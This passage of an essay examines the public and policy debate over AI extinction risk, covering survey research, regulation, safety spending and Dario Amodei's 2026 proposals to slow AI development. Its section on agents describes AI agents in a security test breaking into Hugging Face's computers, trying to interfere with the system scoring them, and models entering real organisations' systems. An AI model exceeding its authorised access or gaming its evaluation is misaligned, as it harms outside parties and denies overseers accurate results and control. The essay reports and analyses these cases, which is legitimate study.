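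The paper's title is a little stronger than its text, where Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of distraction. They also did not measure quite what the critics fear. A person can rate two dangers 9 out of 10, but an editor has to choose one lead story and a committee with one afternoon has to choose its witnesses. The participants answered right after reading five headlines, while the critics are concerned about years of coverage. By 2024, even the group that read nothing in the study had lived through a year of such headlines. Hoes words the result carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

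So the experiments refute the simpler charge that hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias or jobs. They do not test the charge in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, where academic ethicists accuse technology leaders of monopolising the debate. Testing that would require tracking which risks receive newspaper space, parliamentary time and research grants.

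Participants in all groups thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, and about equally serious if they happened. The similar ratings for seriousness are odd, since one of the outcomes is the end of humanity, and they suggest that many people do not take the extreme scenario literally. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups that want stronger rules on AI, argue that extinction warnings have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and do not see themselves in the story. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. If they are right, campaigners against extinction need to talk about present harms more than campaigners against present harms need to talk about extinction.

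### Is the danger still neglected?

In 2017 the European Parliament removed a reference to "the survival of the species" from its resolution on robots, but in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in a speech to the Parliament. Two months later the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional".

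Attention has not risen steadily since. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, complained that alarm had peaked in 2023 and 2024, often expressed in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", before it became fashionable to focus on AI's opportunities. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he thought the world was much nearer to real danger than in 2023. The British and American governments, which had founded AI safety institutes around the time of the summit, both dropped "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025.

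Pollsters ask about AI more often than they did in Hawking's day, and the public may also worry about it more. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reviews opinion research and finds that Americans are consistently more concerned than excited about AI, though many say they are equally both. In a poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in 2023, 61 per cent agreed that AI threatens humanity's future. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing, so these figures measure attention at most.

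Governments have also done more. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of the most powerful models, and presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Regulators can use such a threshold because the most capable systems turned out to need very large, conspicuous computers. California tried again after the veto, and its law of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. No legislature had come close to putting that risk into law in 2018. The California law's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions.

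Safety research is harder to count. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that about 2 per cent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. It defined safety broadly, so the share about keeping control of very capable machines must be smaller. The estimate also excludes papers published after 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

There is no good total for spending on AI safety. AI companies may spend a good deal on it internally, but they do not publish comparable figures, so nobody outside them can say how much. The British institute began with £100 million, well over ten times the combined value of the 37 grants of 2015. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. One per cent of that would be roughly $7 billion.

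Whether all this is "too little" depends on the standard. By the standard of 2012, when the Cambridge founders were seeking money for a few salaries, the neglect is over. Bostrom would compare the effort with the expected loss, which makes almost any sum look small. An economist would ask what another million dollars would achieve, which nobody has measured. Amodei has lately used another standard, whether protective work keeps up with AI development. If engineers need a year to learn how to check one generation of models and a new generation arrives every two years, they have a year to spare. If one arrives every six months, they fall another generation behind each year. Time may then be scarcer than money, since hiring more engineers helps only if the work can be done in parallel.

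### The forecasts of 2014

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek wrote about near-term weapons, the economy and, further off, control:

| Subject | What they wrote in 2014 | By autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Armed forces were considering weapons that choose and kill their own targets | Drones that steer themselves at the end of their flight are in use; diplomats are still talking |
| Economy | AI might bring both great wealth and great dislocation | Enormous investment; signs of trouble for some young workers |
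| Control | In the long term, everything depends on whether anybody can control AI | Some systems have acted against their makers' wishes, and their makers stopped them |

They were right about the direction of all three, but a forecast that something "might" happen can hardly be wrong. The weapons warning was barely a forecast, since armies were already interested in such weapons. In the economy, wealth has come well before dislocation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement.

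The four had also imagined machines out-inventing human researchers. In September, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, counts the solution as a sign of how far the leading companies have come. One theorem does not show that a machine can out-invent people in general, but many sceptics in 2014 would have said that even this was decades away.

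### Agents that went where nobody sent them

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' computer security skills and had not told them to attack anyone outside the test. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, they also tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that about 700 agents took part, and thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests.

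The July incident is strong evidence for one half of the loss-of-control argument, that a system may pursue goals its makers did not intend. The agents seem to have pursued the score much as the robot vacuum cleaner in the 2015 research document pursued dirt, and their makers learned of it only later. In 2014 Kevin Kelly could write that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted, but that is no longer true.

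The evidence is weaker for the other half, that the makers may be unable to stop it. OpenAI contained the agents once it knew about them, and nothing suggests they could have resisted a determined effort to switch them off. But the attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. In 1960, Wiener had warned of this kind of delay.

Alberto suggests that the year's incidents may show ordinary negligence across the industry instead of uncontrollable technology. They may well show negligence, since better barriers would probably have prevented them. That is limited comfort, because the warnings never depended on developers being careful, and barriers have to contain whatever system is inside them. More importantly, the agents were in a hacking test and their makers had asked them to break into things, so the incident is weak evidence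 of whether an accounting system would do the same. Much more would also have to happen for a break-in at one company to lead to the end of humanity. There is still no evidence for the step that Hanson and others doubted, in which a machine gains enough power to defeat everyone who opposes it.

### Pacing the frontier

Amodei drew the stronger conclusion. In June, he had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moved too slowly for AI, and compared governments to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He then proposed better law, including binding audits of the most powerful models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. In September, he also called for slower development. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the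 Frontier*. He cited the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing part in building its successors, which is starting to make Good's conjecture look like a practical prospect.

He proposed three steps. Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same access to its systems as employees have, and let them report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, with governments helping where necessary. The last step was some agreement with authoritarian states, which he expected to be much harder.

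Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. According to Outlook India, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the July attack, which came from inside a test. OpenAI did stop part of the training of its latest models for two weeks that summer, which is more than any leading laboratory had done in response to the 2023 letter.

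Cynics pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that a general slowdown benefits whoever is ahead. Alberto takes Amodei at his word, but notes that two American companies dominated the frontier when he wrote. Letting outsiders watch one's own laboratory requires some sacrifice, so this first step is more convincing evidence of sincerity than the essay.

President Trump rejected the proposal. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto, who also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* describing the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Both governments were treating advanced AI as a weapon that it would be dangerous to lack. Amodei and his supporters were concerned partly about an accident that could harm even the country that developed it first. Trump's position still had some merit, because if AI turns out to be controllable,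 a country that slowed down alone would have given up a great deal of power and wealth for nothing.

On 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it contains no request for anyone to slow down.

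Some prominent researchers still think the whole argument is premature. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the French magazine *Alliancy* in September that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long criticised such models, disputed that OpenAI's latest model was AGI. They may be right, in which case the forecasts of Amodei and Bengio are badly wrong. But Marcus had signed the pause letter in 2023, and one can doubt that these systems will ever match people and still think it unwise to release them carelessly. The agents that got into Hugging Face in July did not need general intelligence to do it.

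In November, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with principles for legislation. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and on how societies govern them, and he writes that people often talk as if the chance of disaster were fixed. This is a useful correction to the surveys, which ask for one number as though nobody could change it. But if the right choices can make the risks "very small", a careful company may also feel justified in continuing to build AI that it fears.

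The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He agrees that careful work handles most problems with today's systems, but he sees no reason to assume the same of superintelligence. He also considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" even at their best, so he thinks that by competing to build superintelligence, the company speeds up its rivals without making the technology safe. Amodei does not say how small "very small" is, whereas Price set a limit of 1 in 10 million.
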